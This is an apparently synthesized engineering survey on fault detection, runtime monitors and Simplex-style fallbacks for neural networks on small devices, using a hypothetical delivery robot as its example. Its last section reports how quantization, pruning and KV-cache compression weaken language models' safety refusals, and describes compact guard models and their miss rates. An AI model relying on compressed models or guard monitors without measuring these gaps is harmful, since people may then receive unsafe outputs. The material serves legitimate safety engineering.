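The row sums of the product AB must equal A times the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its row sums are 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a bit flip changes the 22 to 86, the first row sums to 105, which is 64 more than the expected 41.

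A second sum, in which each entry is multiplied by its column number, locates the error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes this method. Here the second sum should be 63 but comes out as 191, a difference of 128. Dividing 128 by the error of 64 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 64 from that entry corrects it. This works only if each row contains at most one error.

The weights stay the same after deployment, so engineers can compute the row sums of B in advance. A later bit flip in a weight then also breaks the equality. If the device instead computes these sums from weights that are already damaged, both sides still match and the check passes.

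For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the check adds less than 1% to the arithmetic. It also moves more data, which matters when memory is the bottleneck. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) therefore protects only selected layers of a language model.

With integers, the two sides match exactly unless an error has occurred. This suits the robot's 8-bit detector, if the software can access the sums before the chip rounds them back to 8 bits. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a threshold. Khosla measured these differences in 20,000 correct products of 16-bit numbers on a server GPU, and set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million products. At that rate, a floating-point version of the robot's detector that needed 60 products per image would raise a false alarm about every 28 minutes.

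Khosla then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none in 600 tests with flips in the lowest fraction bits, which cause only small errors. Khosla also cites a study of 15 faulty servers in which such a check missed the corruption on 14.

### Limits on activation values

Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *ZOBNN*, observed that the values inside an uncorrupted network fill only a small part of the range that floating-point numbers allow. A flipped exponent bit can produce a value far outside that part. One remedy is to record the largest value each layer produces on normal inputs and cut off anything above it. Another is to choose an activation function with bounded output. ReLU passes large positive values through unchanged, and *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026)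 ranks it last of four types for resisting large bit errors.

*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compared activation functions under flips in the highest exponent bit. The error rate was about 35% with ReLU and 15–18% with two bounded functions. Most of the remaining errors came from weights with a magnitude between 1 and 2. The flip turns these weights into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result, which limiting large values does not repair.

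An 8-bit network gains little from these limits, because calibration has usually already matched the number format to the normal range. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested Ranger, a well-known method of this kind. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the smallest and largest numbers the format could hold. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) found that two such methods removed only 1–2% of the extra error that bit flips caused in 8-bit networks. The delivery robot's engineers can leave these limits out.

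### TERMon

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a monitor that checks whether a network behaves as usual instead of checking its weights. Their test network has about 0.6 million weights and sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 84% accuracy. For each picture, the monitor receives eight numbers:

- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean output of the first convolutional layer, and the share of zeros in it
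- the largest output of the first fully connected layer
- the highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

To find the trusted ranges, Sateesan and Dushku ran the undamaged network on 50,000 training pictures and grouped the results by predicted class. They allowed 1% false alarms in total, so each range leaves out the lowest and the highest 0.0625% of values. If the network answers "cat", any of the eight numbers that falls outside its range for cats raises a flag. Checking each number separately works well when a fault affects only one of them. The standard deviation of the input alone detected 82.4% of pictures with severely altered contrast, while a Mahalanobis distance over all eight numbers detected 27.6%.

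The circuit turns each range check into a comparison of bits. If the thresholds for one number are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a value of 0.7 exceeds the first two and gives the bits 1, 1, 0. If the range for cats runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the first bit must be 1 and the last 0, while the middle bit can be either. With a lower and an upper limit for each of ten classes, each number needs 20 thresholds, which makes 160 bits for all eight numbers. The circuit compares these bits with the patterns of all ten classes at once and takes two clock cycles, about 15 ns at its top speed. On a small FPGA, it uses 3,733 lookup tables (7% of the chip) and an estimated 151 mW.

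The prototype computes the eight numbers on the board's ordinary processor, and the two cycles do not include that time. Sateesan and Dushku argue for hardware because a busy system can delay a software monitor, but a busy processor would also delay the numbers their circuit needs. The delivery robot would gain little from the FPGA. At ten images a second, its microcontroller could easily make the 16 comparisons for one class, and most of the effort is in collecting the numbers from inside the network.

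| Tested at about 1% false alarms | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Undamaged network, normal pictures | 1.03% |
| Eight corrupted 32-bit networks, accuracy practically unchanged | 1.0–1.1% |
| Ten corrupted 32-bit networks that lost 50–74 percentage points | 66.5–100% |
| Photos of house numbers (the SVHN data set) | 13.6% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |

PGD and FGSM alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. FGSM does this in one step, and PGD takes many small steps. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the monitor, so an attacker who tried to evade it would probably succeed more often.

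The monitor is therefore useful for detecting damaged weights but not for judging individual images. The result for weights, however, rests on few independent faults. The 18 corrupted networks come from three random sequences of bit flips, each sampled after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips, so the same few destructive flips recur across the ten harmful cases. Ten flips ruined the network in one sequence, while 200 did no harm in another.

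Sateesan and Dushku repeated the test with 8-bit floating-point weights (FP8). Thirteen networks kept their accuracy, and five dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing. The monitor flagged every picture in those five cases, but in all of them a flip had turned a weight into NaN, so a check for NaN might have caught them without any trusted ranges. Oddly, one network failed after 100 flips but worked again after 200, although the flips were supposed to accumulate. The chance that a later flip repaired the NaN weight is about 1 in 6,000, so the flips may not have accumulated as described.

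A limit check must be written carefully to catch NaN, because comparing NaN with a limit always returns false. The rule "raise an alarm if the value exceeds the limit" therefore misses NaN, while "raise an alarm unless the value is within the limits" catches it. Khosla's own analysis contained this mistake and understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

None of this covers the robot's detector, which uses 8-bit integers. Sateesan and Dushku also tried integer weights, but 500 random flips barely changed the accuracy, so there was too little damage to detect. If the robot's engineers still want a monitor like this, they can start with one set of ranges for all images. It detected corrupted weights as well as class-specific ranges did. The class-specific ranges helped mainly with PGD attacks, detecting 16.1% instead of 4.1%. The engineers should also choose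 a few informative numbers to monitor. With the Mahalanobis distance, a monitor using the eight numbers detected 66.4% of images processed by a heavily damaged network, while one using 128 averages from the last convolutional layer detected only 1.3%.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collects more statistics from every layer and trains a classifier to recognize damage. It reports over 95% detection for 8-bit image networks, with less than 4% more chip area and about 10% more running time. But the detection rates are for a large classifier run in software, while the area figure is for a much smaller one on the chip. No published test shows that the smaller classifier detects as much. For exponent flips in 32-bit networks, the false-alarm rate was 2–3%. If that rate applies per image, the robot would get a false alarm every three to five seconds.

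### Checking a model by its power use

Sometimes engineers cannot read a model's weights because the supplier keeps them secret. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) check such a model by measuring the power the chip draws. They ran four small networks on an STM32F303RC microcontroller and recorded the voltage across a 10-ohm resistor in its power supply 96 million times a second.

Before deployment, each network ran 500 times on the same test input. The recordings were filtered to keep the frequency at which the computation showed up, about 225 kHz, and one was picked at random as a template. The correlations between the template and the other 499 recordings show how much the measurements normally vary. During operation, the device runs the same test input five times. A Mann–Whitney U test then compares the new correlations with the old ones and triggers an alarm if a difference that large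 would be extremely unlikely by chance.

Paul and Zuzak made 300 altered versions of each network. They retrained the whole network to respond to a hidden trigger in 100 versions, retrained only the last layer on wrong labels in another 100, and changed four weights in the remaining 100. With five recordings, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered versions and raised no false alarms in 400 tests of unaltered networks. It also detected single flipped bits in an earlier layer.

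With three recordings, however, between 26% and 77% of the undamaged networks triggered an alarm. Paul and Zuzak explain that the test needs at least five recordings. But a threshold this strict should make false alarms very rare with three recordings too, so the measurements probably violated one of the test's assumptions. The perfect result with five recordings is hard to rely on until someone finds out which one.

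The method also has practical limits. Every device needs its own template, and a new one after every update. A change in temperature or a failing component can look like tampering. The microcontroller ran only the network, but the robot's GPU module runs several programs at once, and their power use would overlap.

Testing the robot's detector with a stored image uses far fewer resources. Whenever the robot stands still, for example at a lift, the detector can process a picture of a person, and the software can compare the output with the known correct one. This would expose an accelerator that reports "no person" for every image, but it would miss any damage that does not change the output for that picture.

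### A network that repairs itself

Ma and Bloom train a network so that damaged weights stand out. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights towards a mixture of at most 32 smooth wave patterns. A flipped high bit produces a spike that does not fit the mixture. The program then estimates the suspicious weight from the others in the row, so it does not need a spare copy.

They tested this on six small 8-bit networks that predict quantities such as house prices. The repaired networks tolerated about twice as many flipped bits as unprotected ones before their error rose by 5%. Networks with ordinary error-correcting memory, which fixes one flip per group of bits, tolerated 1.6 times as many as unprotected ones. When flips were rare, error-correcting memory usually did better than the repair method.

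With repair, a network that processes one input at a time needs about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, even if it repairs its weights only once every 256 runs. Engineers also have to train the network from scratch, and one of the six networks had an 11.8% larger error before any bit had flipped. Ma and Bloom conclude that the method is unnecessary in ordinary conditions on the ground. The delivery robot can instead reload its weights from a clean copy in permanent storage.

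### Whether to react to every flipped bit

Sateesan and Dushku argue that a device should not always react to a bit flip that changes nothing. Many flips are harmless, and restarting or reloading can be a burden on a satellite or a remote sensor. Ma and Bloom cite a rate in low Earth orbit of about one flip per million bits per day. At that rate, a satellite with the robot's detector would have about 80 flips a day. If each one caused a half-minute restart, the satellite would lose 40 minutes a day, mostly to harmless flips.

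However, a flip that leaves average accuracy unchanged may still be dangerous. Like the 8-bit conversion, it could make the detector miss more people in low light, and a behavior monitor might detect nothing unusual while the robot drives along an empty corridor. Flips that are harmless individually also accumulate.

How a device responds to corrupted weights should depend on how much the response disrupts its operation. At the earlier estimate of a 10% chance of a flip per month, the robot would have about one flip every ten months, and reloading 4,000 bytes takes a fraction of a second, so it should repair every flip as soon as a checksum detects it. A satellite can do the same if it can repair a block without restarting. Behavior monitoring is still useful for errors in the arithmetic and for accelerators whose weights can't be read back.

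The robot should also record each repair. Two random flips in the same block within a few months would be extremely unlikely, so a repeat probably means that the memory is failing and needs replacing, even if the robot has never missed a person.

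## Choosing alarm rules and fallbacks

The delivery robot's monitor checks 36,000 images an hour, so if it flags 1% of normal images, it raises 360 false flags an hour. The engineers therefore need a rule for how many flags trigger an alarm, and a fallback that takes over when the alarm goes off.

### Counting flags over several images

The monitor that Sateesan and Dushku built raises an alarm when at least two of the last three images carry a flag. Suppose each normal image triggers a flag with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two flags can occur in three ways, because any of the three images can be the one without a flag, and each way has probability p²(1 − p). Three flags have probability p³. The chance of a false alarm in one window of three images is therefore:

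P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At the measured rate of 1.03%, P is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A new window ends with every image, so the robot would have about 11 alarm windows an hour. Because windows overlap and two consecutive flags trigger two of them, this amounts to seven or eight separate alarms an hour.

Requiring four flags in six images is much stricter. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that this rule would raise one false alarm in 9.2 million images, or about 256 hours of driving. The fault in the table is the damaged network that was hardest for their monitor to detect, with 66.5% of images flagged.

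| Rule | False alarms, if flags are independent | Chance that the first full window catches the fault | Longest wait after the first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | about 370 an hour | 67% | none |
| Two in three | 7–8 an hour | 74% | 200 ms |
| Three in three | one in 26 hours | 29% | 200 ms |
| Four in six | one in 256 hours | 68% | 500 ms |

The robot currently needs three detections in a row to confirm a person. If the detector finds a person in 90% of images, this rule confirms the person from the first three images only 73% of the time, while requiring two detections in three images would do so 97% of the time. If the detector also reports a nonexistent person in 0.1% of images, the two-in-three rule would cause an unnecessary stop about every 14 hours, which seems acceptable given the more reliable detection.

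If the four-in-six rule's alarm has to trigger the brake, confirmation can take 500 ms instead of the 200 ms in the reaction-time budget. The total reaction time then rises from 0.6 to 0.9 s, and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.34 m/s.

Using both rules avoids most of this loss. Two flags in three images make the robot slow to 0.5 m/s, and four in six make it stop. Slowing at full braking takes 0.67 s, so if the slowdown starts after the third image, the result for the sixth arrives while the robot is still braking. If that result triggers a stop, the robot keeps braking and no distance is lost. In the worst order of flags, the slowdown starts after the fifth image, and the safe speed is 1.42 m/s. If each false slowdown lasts 3 s, the robot loses about 15 s of driving time an hour.

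### Why the real rate may be much higher

All these false-alarm figures depend on the flags being independent, but successive video images are nearly identical. Suppose false flags come from patches of glare that each last six images. The 360 flags an hour then form 60 groups, and every group triggers the four-in-six rule. The robot gets 60 false alarms an hour instead of one every 256 hours, although the share of flagged images is the same.

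Sateesan and Dushku measured their rate on 8,000 separate pictures, so their data cannot show how flags cluster in a video. They state the assumption and ask for tests on normal inputs in their original order. For the robot, the engineers would count alarms during ordinary drives. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 256 hours, they need about 768 hours without one. Ten robots each working one eight-hour shift a day would take about ten days. The drives should include the sunniest corridor at the worst time of day.

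### Taking over while the robot can still stop

An alarm must come while the fallback can still prevent the collision. The Simplex architecture is a common design for switching in time. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does most of the driving, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary. On the delivery robot, the driving program is the complex controller, and the microcontroller runs the decision module and a simple braking program.

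*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can start there and keep the system safe from then on. A state can be safe at the moment without being recoverable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot avoid the wall.

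Their switching rule looks one step ahead. The decision module predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, which is still possible because the current state is recoverable. For the robot, the predicted state has to satisfy:

d ≥ 0.2 + 0.1v + v²/2a

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest obstacle after the next 100 ms step, v is the speed at that point, and a is the braking deceleration of 1.5 m/s². The 0.2 is the margin in meters, and 0.1v is the distance the robot rolls while the brake takes hold. At a steady 1.5 m/s, the microcontroller takes over when the obstacle is 1.25 m away. At 0.5 m/s with an obstacle 0.42 m ahead, it would allow a command to hold the speed, which requires 0.38 m. It would reject a command to accelerate at 1.5 m/s², which requires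 0.46 m.

The rule depends on the distance d being correct. A detector result can be up to 150 ms old when it arrives, which can make the obstacle seem 22 cm farther away than it is. If the detector misses a person, d is the distance to something behind them. Simplex therefore protects the robot from bad driving decisions, but from bad perception only if the microcontroller has another way to measure distance.

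The obstacle may also move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) deals with this by computing all the positions that a car and the vehicles around it could reach, and switching controllers when these regions meet. To stop before meeting someone who walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot would need about 3 m at full speed, instead of 1.25 m. It reliably detects people only up to 2 m away, so it cannot guarantee this at full speed, but it can at 0.5 m/s, where it needs 1.2 m.

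Computing such regions takes processing time that a small device may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes Simplex as suitable for real-time systems with few resources, and notes that conditions worked out in advance take very little computation to check. But these conditions can become too cautious and take control away unnecessarily. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check the backup controller's plans during operation, so nobody has to prove beforehand that this controller is safe. In their case studies, the system prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. For a robot that only has to brake in a straight line, the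 formula above is enough.

The decision module must also decide when to give control back. If it does this as soon as the state is recoverable, the robot may alternate rapidly between driving and braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which stay in the fallback until they meet a separate condition. The robot's reset procedure already requires ten results with increasing image numbers, which is a suitable condition here too. The robot should also have come to a complete stop.

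### A system that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this idea to fighter jets, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It continuously predicts the path of one fixed maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up. If that path plus a buffer would touch the terrain, the system starts the maneuver.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, and by 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had four saves. A sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto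 GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), puts the total at ten pilots saved in nine aircraft.

The developers gave false alarms unusual weight. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the pilots' timing, the developers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

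Building staff who keep finding the delivery robot stopped for no reason may likewise ask someone to disable its monitor. But avoiding collisions is harder for the robot than for an aircraft with Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. The robot has to avoid people, who can step out of doorways and whose positions aren't on any map.

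### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What it needs | Time to take effect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brake and microcontroller | 1 s from full speed | The robot may block a door or an escape route |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s | Speed sensor and a working detector | 0.7 s from full speed | Does not prevent a collision if the detector misses people |
| Simpler model | A second model, already in memory | Tenths of a second | May fail on the same images |
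| Person on site takes over | Someone nearby and a way to move the robot | Seconds to minutes | Often nobody is there |
| Remote operator | Radio and a usable camera image | Seconds, plus network delay | No connection in lifts; a dirty lens affects the operator too |

The choice of fallback depends on what has failed. Slowing down is suitable when a fault is only suspected, such as after two flags in three images, because the detector probably still works and the robot has only a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at full speed. If the images have frozen, the robot has to stop. A simpler model is a useful fallback if the engineers know its limits. For example, a small detector that finds people only within 1 m would allow a speed of 0.89 m/s at the usual reaction time.

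Human help should come after the robot has slowed down or stopped. A remote operator might need five seconds to understand the situation, and the robot would roll 7.5 m in that time. The Duckietown robots hit obstacles because an automatic stop came about a second late, and a person would take longer than that to respond.

Stopping is dangerous in some places and for some machines. A pump that delivers a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure must keep running. Hobbs and colleagues point out that many vehicles cannot come to rest, so an airplane may circle in a safe area and a spacecraft may move to a safe orbit. Some fallbacks must also stay blocked at certain times. For example, Auto GCAS must not start its maneuver during aerial refueling.

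The robot can avoid most dangerous stops by checking before it enters a place where it must not stand. It should cross a lift threshold only if its monitors show no problem, the far side is clear and the battery has enough charge. If an alarm comes halfway across, the robot has to stop if it detects a person. Otherwise it can creep clear at the pace of someone using a walking aid, say 0.2 m/s, with a contact bumper that cuts the motors. During a fire alarm, it should leave the escape route if it can do so safely. Staff also need a handle that releases the brake, because a heavy robot is hard to push aside with its spring brake closed.

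### Where to run the monitor

| Placement | Continues to work if | Still shares with the model | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same processor core | The model gives wrong answers | Everything | Processor time |
| Separate core | One program hangs or overloads its own core | Memory, chip temperature, power | One core |
| Separate microcontroller | The GPU module crashes, overheats or runs out of memory | Battery, possibly sensors | Almost none, since it is already on board |
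| Separate FPGA | The GPU module fails, as with a microcontroller | Battery, possibly sensors | About 1.2 Wh per shift, going by the estimated power of Sateesan and Dushku's monitor |

Sateesan and Dushku point out that an attacker who takes over a device's software may also disable a monitor that runs there. Their circuit sends its alarm to the processor and, over a separate wire, to an external safety controller. The separate wire matters because a crashed processor cannot react to an alarm. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the decision module and the simple controller on an FPGA, separate from the processor that runs the complex controller.

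The robot's image monitor has to stay on the GPU module, while the microcontroller runs the simple checks and controls the brake.

### What separate chips can still have in common

Suppose the model and its monitor each fail on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. If 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both, both fail on about one trip in 20,000, or 50 times as often. A small shared weakness can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a second chip.

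If one voltage regulator supplies both chips, the voltage drop on a ramp resets both. The microcontroller should have its own regulator and a capacitor. A 10-millifarad capacitor discharging from 5 to 3.3 V can supply 50 mW for about 1.4 s, long enough to stop the robot and record what happened. If this supply also fails, the spring closes the brake.

A shared clock is harder to notice. If the microcontroller took its clock signal from the GPU module and that signal slowed to half its frequency, a 300 ms limit would last 600 ms, and every timing rule would still appear to hold. Giving the microcontroller its own crystal avoids this and costs very little.

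Sensors are the hardest case. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design for drones in which both controllers receive the same sensor data, so a wrong reading can mislead both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a computation remain vulnerable to shared faults and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensors. An ultrasonic sensor connected directly to the microcontroller would still measure distance when the camera lens is smeared, though it can fail in other ways, such as when soft clothing absorbs the sound.

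The microcontroller's program can also hang. A watchdog timer is a counter that resets the processor unless the program restarts the counter in time. With a limit of 50 ms, the robot rolls 7.5 cm before the reset closes the brake. The watchdog needs its own clock, and the program should restart the counter only after completing all its checks. Programmers often make the mistake of letting a separate timer routine restart the counter, but that routine may keep running after the main program has stopped.

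Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing "heartbeat" messages and for values outside a reasonable range, including in the data that the fallback uses. A faulty navigation unit, for example, must not make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The robot's spring brake has the advantage of needing no data.

### What stays on when the battery is low

Switching off the image monitor at 15% charge, as the power manager did in the hazard analysis, is a bad idea even if the robot then slows to 0.5 m/s, because it extends the running time very little. With 15 Wh left, the robot can run for 75 minutes at 12 W with the monitor on, and switching it off adds only 3 minutes.

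Those three minutes don't help, because with the monitor off the robot drives at a third of its full speed and uses more than twice as much energy to get home. A 300 m trip takes 200 s at full speed and uses about 0.7 Wh. At 0.5 m/s it takes 600 s and uses about 1.5 Wh, even if the motors draw only a third of their usual power, because the GPU module still draws 7 W.

While moving, the robot needs the camera, the detector, the image monitor, the wheel sensors and the microcontroller. It can give up new deliveries, map uploads and the parcel light. At 5% charge, which still gives it about 25 minutes, it should drive to the nearest place where it blocks nobody and park. The GPU module can then switch off. The microcontroller and a small radio should stay on to report the robot's position. At 0.1 W, 1 Wh would power them for ten hours.

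### Estimating risk during operation

Fixed alarm rules treat a flag in a bright, empty corridor like one in a dark, crowded lobby. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, instead estimate the current risk from the conditions. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which has the possible threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers in between. The rate at which a threat gets past all the barriers is:

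rate of harm = rate of threat × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

P₁ and P₂ are the barriers' chances of success under the current conditions. Suppose six people an hour step into the delivery robot's path, the driving program fails to brake for one in 1,000 of them, and the microcontroller's independent check fails one time in 100. The formula gives about one collision every 17,000 hours. If low light raises the driving program's failure rate to one in 100, the formula gives about one collision every 1,700 hours, and the robot might slow down in response.

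The formula assumes that the barriers share no causes of failure. If both rely on the same camera, and the check fails in half the cases where the driving program does, the low-light figure becomes one collision in 33 hours.

Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in 608 runs with rain, glare and camera faults. The estimates followed the observed collisions better than any constant rate would have, but they were too high when the risk was high. The car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, far more than would be allowed on a road, so the method is untested at the low rates that matter for a usable robot. It estimates each barrier's success rate by counting failures in simulation, and adds one to the count so that the estimated failure rate is never zero. After 300 runs without a failure, it still assumes a failure rate of 0.3%.

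The risk calculation took 0.3 ms, and Hartsell and colleagues call it suitable for devices with limited resources. But the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle from 24 to 217 ms on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards. That would exceed the robot's reaction-time limit. In a second simulation, of an underwater vehicle, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster weakened and fell to 0.15 after another program redistributed the thrust. Hartsell and colleagues leave using the estimate to choose a controller or a fallback for future work.

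### Automatic recovery

After a fallback has made the robot safe, the fault still needs repair. In *From Sensors to Silicon*, Darvishi (2026) built a system that tries to repair faults without human help, on a board that combines processors with an FPGA. It collects data on the sensors, the model's confidence, the chip's activity, power, temperature and the network. From these data it estimates which of five causes are present: a bad sensor, unfamiliar data, an attack, a hardware fault or overload. It then chooses a remedy that should respect limits on time, energy and quality, and checks whether it worked. If the evidence is unclear, the system waits or calls for help.

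| Remedy | Median time to a confirmed recovery | Distance the robot rolls at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another sensor | 213 ms | 0.32 m |
| Change clock speed or resources | 257 ms | 0.39 m |
| Switch model or number format | 358 ms | 0.54 m |
| Reset or reconfigure the hardware | 765 ms | 1.15 m |
| Move the work to a server | 964 ms | 1.45 m |

Darvishi reports that the system acted in 86.8% of cases and succeeded in 92.4% of those. In normal operation it added 3.1% to the time and 4.1% to the energy for each inference. When the system didn't check the results of its remedies, the share it wrongly counted as successful rose from 1.1% to 7.4%.

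The success rates need confirmation. Together, the two percentages imply that the system repaired about 80% of all cases, but the paper's breakdown of outcomes gives 87.4%. The corresponding figures agree for a simpler controller in the comparison. The paper also calls its accuracies for pairs of simultaneous causes "provisional". Darvishi introduced the faults deliberately, and accuracy fell when several occurred at once or when data were missing.

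The supervisor runs on a separate core of the same chip. In the experiments, Darvishi assumes that this core, its clock and the recovery controls always work, and leaves independent watchdogs and a duplicate supervisor to future work. On the delivery robot, the microcontroller should therefore keep control of the brake, though such a system could propose a repair.

All these times also start when the system has enough evidence for a diagnosis, so the robot should slow down or stop before attempting a repair. After reloading the detector, for example, the robot can stand still and run it on the stored picture of a person. If the detector finds the person and ten new camera results follow, the robot may drive on at 0.5 m/s and return to full speed after a minute without flags. If the same fault comes back within the hour, the robot should park and call a technician.

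## Monitoring language models and robot-control models on the device

Suppose the delivery robot's next version takes spoken instructions and has an arm for handing over parcels. A small language model turns each instruction into commands, such as "go to room 214". A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers can check the weights of both models as before, but the outputs are much harder to monitor than a person detector's.

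People phrase the same instruction in different ways, and a VLA can fail when the wording changes. In tests in *OGAM* (2026), four VLAs completed all ten tasks with the standard instructions. With reworded instructions and the same scenes, OpenVLA succeeded in 63 of 130 attempts, while π0.5, the best of the four, succeeded in 119.

Running times also vary more for a language model than for the person detector, which does the same arithmetic for every image. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer answer takes more time. On a Jetson AGX Orin, *LiteVLA-H* (2026) needed 51 ms for a single movement token and 165 ms for three sentences and a movement cue. On the more powerful Jetson AGX Thor, *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured a typical time of 405 ms for the VLA π0.5 and a median of 250 ms for a version of OpenVLA, which took more than 360 ms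 in 5% of runs. Engineers therefore have to limit the length of an answer as well as the time allowed for it.

Many possible harms do not fit a short rule. For example, "Take these scissors to room 12" is an ordinary instruction unless someone in room 12 has just threatened a colleague, and a formula over speed, distance and time cannot express that condition.

### How compression affects refusals

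Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Quantizing or pruning a model to fit a small board can weaken the effect of this training, even if the model still writes well.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of converting weights to 4 bits. In seven of these, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 2 points or rose. Refusals changed by less than 3 points with the 4- to 8-bit versions of GGUF, a file format for running models on small machines, although one of the six models failed Kadadekar's full set of checks at 4 bits. The number of bits alone therefore does not show whether a model is safe.

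In the worst case, the refusal rate of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Compression rarely improves a model that much, so something else may have changed too, such as how the software formatted the prompts.

Pruning can do similar damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layer blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. The test looked for typical refusal phrases, so it counted nonsensical answers as failures to refuse. The pruned models may have given such answers, since the pruned Llama model produced readable function calls (structured commands that other software carries out) for only 6% of the prompts that asked for one. The study therefore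 shows that the models refused less often, but not that harmful answers rose by the same amount.

Further training can restore refusals, but the result depends on the training examples. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. After pruning and retraining with safety examples, it again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. When retrained without safety examples, it refused only 6% of the harmless prompts but also only 50% of the unsafe ones. Engineers should report both rates, because averaging them hides this trade-off.

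A language model also needs working memory, called the KV cache, to hold intermediate results for every token in the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that quantizing the cache also affects refusals. Qwen's refusals collapsed at 6 bits and Mistral 7B's at 4, while those of Llama and Gemma held until 2 bits.

Other studies found little effect or an improvement. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a model produced toxic text in 10 of 500 outputs at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. With so few cases, the test could have missed a 50% increase, and it measured toxic language, not whether the model agrees to harmful requests. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights linked to unsafe outputs, which raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. According to earlier research summarized in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens safety but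 sometimes strengthens refusals. As with the person detector, the robot's engineers have to measure the effect on the version they will install.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that reads a request, an answer or both and labels it safe or unsafe. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) built an early example for phones, Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, by removing 4 of the 16 layer blocks in a small Llama model and converting the weights to 4 bits. They also cut the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a guard needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. Training the model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters recovered some of the lost accuracy. The finished model takes up 440 MB instead of 2.8 GB and produced its first token within 2.5 s on a phone's main processor.

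In English, the guard wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless conversations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful conversations found, was 0.904. Calculating from these figures, it would have missed about 11% of harmful conversations if they made up half of the test set. The same calculation gives 17% for German and 29% for Hindi.

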